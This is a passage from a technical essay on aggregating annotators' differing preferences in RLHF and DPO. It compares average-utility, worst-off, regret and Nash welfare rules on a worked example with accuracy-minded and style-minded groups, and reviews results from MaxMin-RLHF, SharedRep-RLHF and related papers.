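The worst-off rule and the regret rule favour opposite groups here. The style group can never get more than 1, so the worst-off rule chooses that group's favourite response three quarters of the time to keep the two groups' rewards level. The regret rule keeps their regrets level instead, and it chooses the accuracy group's favourite three quarters of the time because that group can lose as much as 3. Neither rule takes account of group size, so both would give the same figures if only 1% of people attended to accuracy.

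A policy that mixes the two responses also gives everyone some wrong answers. At $p = 1/4$, three out of four answers are wrong, so mixing is a poor way to be fair to people who asked a factual question. If the groups could have separate chatbots, there would be no need to compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* suggests that one policy for all may be preferable when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes, but in such cases a developer might not want to decide by adding up tastes at all.

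### No common zero and no common unit

All of these rules except the majority vote compare one group's utilities with another's. But choices reveal only differences in utility, so adding a constant to one group's reward function changes none of its choices.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this to narrow down the possible rules. Consider any rule $f$ that turns the list of groups' rewards for a response into one score. Let $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ be the lists for two responses. Changing the groups' constants adds the same list $\mathbf{c}$ to both, and the choice between the responses shouldn't depend on $\mathbf{c}$. The proof takes this to mean that

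$$f(\mathbf{r}_2 + \mathbf{c}) - f(\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{c}) = \psi(\mathbf{r}_2 - \mathbf{r}_1)$$

for some function $\psi$. It follows that $\psi(\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{d}) = \psi(\mathbf{r}) + \psi(\mathbf{d})$, and the only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. The average is the weighted sum that counts everybody equally.

Unlike a weighted sum, the worst-off rule depends on the constants. If we add 2 to the style group's utility for every response, its members would make the same choices, but the worst-off rule now sets $3p = 2 + (1-p)$, which raises $p$ from 25% to 75%. The regret rule avoids this problem because a group's regret is the difference between two of its own utilities, so the constant cancels.

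Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of types, and that a developer could then optimise any welfare rule. This is possible in the models they describe because utility is a weighted sum of attributes with no constant, so a response with none of the attributes is worth zero to everyone. In the two-group example, this means that an inaccurate plain response leaves both groups equally badly off. Choices between responses could not confirm that assumption.

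Regret and average utility still depend on the unit in which each group's utility is measured. The table changes only the style group's utilities.

| Style group's utility (accurate, polished) | Average utility | Worst-off group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Always accurate | 25% accurate | 75% accurate |
| (2, 3) | Always accurate | 75% accurate | 75% accurate |
| (0, 3) | Always polished | 50% accurate | 50% accurate |
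| (0, 0.5) | Always accurate | 14% accurate | 86% accurate |

A developer who decided that each group's favourite response is worth the same would get the third row. Carelessness could produce the last row, since people who answer more randomly appear to have smaller weights. The worst-off rule then gives the careless group its favourite response more often, while the regret rule gives it less often. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, shows the accurate response 30% of the time in the first, third and last rows, because the result doesn't depend on the units of utility. It does depend on the constants added to the utilities.

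Annotators could exploit the aggregation rule by misreporting their preferences. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, compare them to people who leave extreme ratings online to pull the overall score towards their own view. They design a system of charges that makes honest reporting each annotator's best strategy. Without something like it, the style group would gain from exaggerating its preference if the developer used average utility or regret, and from understating it if the developer used the worst-off rule.

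### Zeros as missing data

The calculations so far assume that the style group's zero weight on accuracy reflects what its members want. But they may ignore accuracy because they can't check it. In that case, the zero shows only that accuracy didn't affect their choices, and the data don't show how much they value it.

One way to fill the gap is to assign the style group the same weight of 3 on accuracy as people who attend to it. The accurate response is then worth 3 to the style group, and the polished one is still worth 1. Both groups do best with the accurate response, so all four rules always choose it, provided the majority vote also uses the filled-in utilities.

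There is a good case for doing this. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date usually doesn't know it, and a wrong date harms her whether or not she would have spotted it as an annotator. If the developer reads her zero as indifference, he will treat the people who rely on the chatbot most as the ones who care least about its mistakes. In the Norwegian coral survey, people who had skipped the explanations seemed to fall back on cost, which gives this reading some support. The case is weaker for style. Anyone who reads a response can see whether it is polished, so people who ignore polish probably don't mind its absence.

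The objection is that the developer would be overriding what people expressed. Nobody in the style group has shown a weight of 3 on accuracy. People who check facts may do so because they care more about accuracy than others do, in which case 3 is too high for everyone else. The argument for overriding people would also allow a developer to dismiss any inconvenient indifference as ignorance. But the British health service managers who had tried the advice line and then ignored advice seem to have known what they were turning down.

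Borrowing a weight also assumes that the two groups' utilities are in the same unit, but noisier choices shrink a person's estimated weights. If the style group's choices are four times as noisy as the accuracy group's, its weight of 1 on style is equivalent to 4 on the accuracy group's scale. Polish would then outweigh the borrowed 3 on accuracy, and the style group would still be better off with the polished response. Nobody in this example attends to both attributes, so nobody's choices show how much accuracy matters relative to style. The three-group example is safer because 40% of its annotators weigh both, at a ratio of three to one.

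In reality a group is likely to contain both kinds of people. Suppose a share $m$ of the style group can't check accuracy but would give it a weight of 3, and the others don't care. The accurate response's lead in average utility is

$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.7\,\big[\,m(3-1) - (1-m)\,\big] = 0.2 + 2.1m,$$

which rises steadily as more of the zeros turn out to be missing data. The worst-off rule doesn't respond like this. People who can't check get $3p + (1-p)$, which is never less than the $3p$ that the accuracy group gets, so they are never the worst off. Their regret, $2(1-p)$, is never the largest either. The two rules therefore go on showing the accurate response 25% and 75% of the time as long as anyone at all is truly indifferent, and switch to 100% only when the last such person disappears.

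A developer could estimate $m$ by showing a random half of annotators a fact-check, as suggested earlier for finding hidden differences, and seeing how many change their choice.

### Learning the average from annotators

The remaining problem with average utility is how to estimate it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers what a developer can do within DPO if she knows something about who gave each label.

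The least demanding approach needs only pairs of labels from the same person. These reveal how much people differ, because two labels from one person are more alike than labels from two different people. If $D_u$ is the utility difference between two responses for type $u$, $\bar D$ is its average and $\operatorname{Var}(D_u)$ its variance, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(D_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar D) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar D)\operatorname{Var}(D_u).$$

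Ordinary DPO uses only the first term, and the corrected version adds the second. In a small simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured compromise responses that the ideal policy would rank lower, and the correction fixed this.

The correction wouldn't fix the two-group example. An ordinary fit puts the accurate response 0.10 behind the polished one, although it should be 0.20 ahead. With the variance estimated by the paper's formula, the corrected fit puts it 0.17 behind. The correction is zero when $\bar D$ is zero, so a response that gets less than half the votes still scores lower, and allowing for differences between people increases the estimated gap. The expansion also leaves out a term that depends on how skewed those differences are, which matters most when a minority cares a lot and the majority cares a little.

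A second approach is to get a label from every type on every pair and keep only the pairs on which all of them agree. This works because, for the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(D)/\sigma(-D) = e^{D}$, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y)}{P(\text{all prefer } y')} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(D_u)}{\sigma(-D_u)} = e^{\sum_u D_u}.$$

The odds that a unanimous panel prefers one response to the other depend only on the sum of its annotators' utility differences, which has the same sign as the average. For panels of three accuracy annotators and seven style annotators, the sum is $3 \times 3 - 7 \times 1 = 2$, so 88% of unanimous panels would prefer the accurate response. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

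The paper proves that this waste is unavoidable. With more than three types, any loss function of this kind that recovers the best policy has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. In a test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text, the unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the simulation redrew the labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so it never lost a pair. Real annotators would probably not relabel the same pair so many times. The paper's more practical suggestion is to train a separate reward model for each type, average them and use the average to relabel the data.

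### How much average utility is at risk

Even with anonymous labels, a developer can ask how badly a method might perform. *Distortion of AI Alignment* defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda(u(y) - u(y')))$, where a higher $\lambda$ means more decisive choices.

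The worst case looks a lot like the two groups. A small minority values one response at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values that response at 0 and all the others at a tiny amount $\epsilon$. When people compare the minority's favourite with another response, each member of the minority moves the expected vote away from 50% by $\sigma(\lambda) - \tfrac12$. Each member of the majority moves it by only $\lambda\epsilon/4$, because the logistic curve has slope $\lambda/4$ near zero. Per unit of utility, the mild preferences count for more by a factor of

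$$\frac{\lambda/4}{\sigma(\lambda) - \tfrac12} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

If the groups' sizes make every vote come out at exactly 50%, the minority's response has 1.66 times the average utility of any other response when $\lambda = 3$, and 5.0 times when $\lambda = 10$. Anonymous labels can't show which response this is, so no method that gets one label per person can guarantee a lower distortion when there are many responses. Dividing the two groups' utilities in the example by 3 puts them on this scale with $\lambda = 3$. A policy that always gives the polished response then has a distortion of $0.9/0.7 = 1.29$, which is bad but below the 1.66 possible for this $\lambda$.

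Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. The guarantee still holds when the policy must stay close to a reference model.

RLHF can do far worse under that restriction. Suppose there are three responses and $\lambda = 10$. C has utility 1 and A has utility 0.1 for almost everyone, while B has utility 1 for 0.02% of people and 0 for the rest. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B's few supporters make it beat C slightly more often than A does (0.0245% of the time against 0.0223%), so the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference model also almost never produces C, the trained policy is limited to A and B. It produces B, although A has 500 times the average utility.

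Nash learning protects against failures like this, but it doesn't help the two groups. With two responses and no penalty for drifting from the reference policy, it follows the majority of labels and always gives the polished response. The theory also assumes that everybody has the same $\lambda$, so, like average utility, it treats someone who hesitates as having less at stake.

### Training for the worst-off group

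*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the worst-off rule to RLHF from the egalitarian tradition in social choice theory. The method sorts annotators into groups and trains a reward model for each. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Their first experiment included non-attendance by design. In 80% of the labels, simulated annotators compared film reviews only on how positive they were, and in the other 20% only on how short they were. A policy trained on one pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were positive and short. This shows that the method can keep a policy from ignoring a minority's attribute. But a review can easily be both positive and short, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one group can gain only if the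 other loses.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups, each with its own instructions. There were three such pairs of groups. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward, groups equal in size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

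The large gain for the second group comes from comparing MaxMin with the result for lopsided data in the last row. MaxMin's reward models seem to have been trained on equal-sized groups, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and the gains over it are small. Each win rate in these averages comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of a group's own ideal policy by an amount that grows as the group gets smaller and more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but no single policy, including the MaxMin policy, can match two conflicting ideals. The shortfall they measure is a form of regret, although their method maximises the lowest reward instead of minimising the largest regret.

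The method works poorly when the worst-off group is very small, because that group's reward model is then trained on very few labels. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) therefore build every group's reward from the same few lists of weights, as the low-rank model does for individuals, so that they can use the whole dataset to estimate those weights. They tested this on film reviews and maths problems. For the reviews, everyone liked brevity and the minority also wanted a positive tone. For the maths problems, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted detailed steps. The table gives the minority's average score.

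| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped at every minority size in the reviews, but in the maths problems only when the minority was 10% or less. The shared method's maths scores tend to fall as the minority supplies more of the labels. Extra data shouldn't cause this, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

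Sharing labels between groups helps only when the groups attend to some of the same attributes. If one group attends only to accuracy and another only to style, neither group's labels would help estimate the other's weights. In the three-group example, labels from the 40% who weigh both attributes would help estimate the weights of both other groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose regret instead. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for group $k$ and $r_k$ its reward, the group's regret under a policy $\pi$ is

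$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

The method first gives every group the same influence on a round of DPO training. After each round, it recalculates the groups' regrets and gives more influence to those with the largest. With simulated annotators from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for choosing at random among the groups' policies. For the simulated personalities, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. This is a 17% reduction compared with ordinary DPO. The paper describes the method as almost halving the regret for the personalities, which is true only in comparison with choosing at random.

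These regrets are also calculated for the groups that EM-DPO found, using the rewards implied by its own policies. There were three personalities and four groups. If one group's policy blends two opposite personalities, the group's regret can be low even though the policy serves both personalities badly.

### Who sits on the panel

The worst-off and regret rules need every group to be present in the data, and average utility needs the groups in the right proportions. For the two groups, the accurate response has the higher average utility when $3q > 1 - q$, where $q$ is the share who attend to accuracy, so $q$ must be above 25%. The true share is 30%, so a fairly small error in the annotator panel's make-up would reverse the decision.

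Developers who worry about representation often balance a panel by age, gender or country, but this doesn't necessarily balance it by what annotators attend to. Suppose the annotators are crowdworkers paid per task, and only 20% of those in each age group and each country check facts. The panel could match the population's demographics perfectly and still lead the developer to choose the polished response.

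Balancing a panel by demographics does little to reduce chance variation in what its members attend to, even if demographics partly predict attention. Suppose half the population are graduates, and 40% of graduates check facts compared with 20% of everyone else, so 30% do overall. A random panel of 100 people would have about an 11% chance of including fewer than 25 who check facts. Fixing the number of graduates at 50 would reduce the standard error of the panel's share only from 4.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Balancing does protect against lopsided recruitment. If four fifths of the panel weren't graduates, the expected share who check facts would fall to 24%.

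There seems to be no study of how well demographics predict which attributes annotators ignore, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute differences in preferences to people's social and cultural backgrounds, but they define the groups in their experiments by preference. In the four-country experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues, knowing each annotator's country barely improved accuracy. Demographics also explained little of how PRISM participants used the rating scale. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, however, reanalysed a Pew survey in which people's willingness to consider buying an electric car differed by political leaning. But that question is politically charged, so the answers are weak evidence about whether Democrats or Republicans are more likely to check a date.

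Measuring attention itself would be more direct. A developer could give each annotator about ten pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, as proposed earlier, and weight the groups to match the chatbot's users. She would need to run the same test on a sample of users, because people who depend on an answer may read it more carefully than annotators who are paid to compare answers.

Matching the annotators to the users makes sense only if the zero weights reflect preferences. If people ignore accuracy because they can't check it, recruiting them in proportion to their share of users reproduces that share of uninformative labels. The developer would do better to have people with the relevant knowledge check the facts, then show the results to a broad panel and let its members decide how much accuracy they would give up for style.
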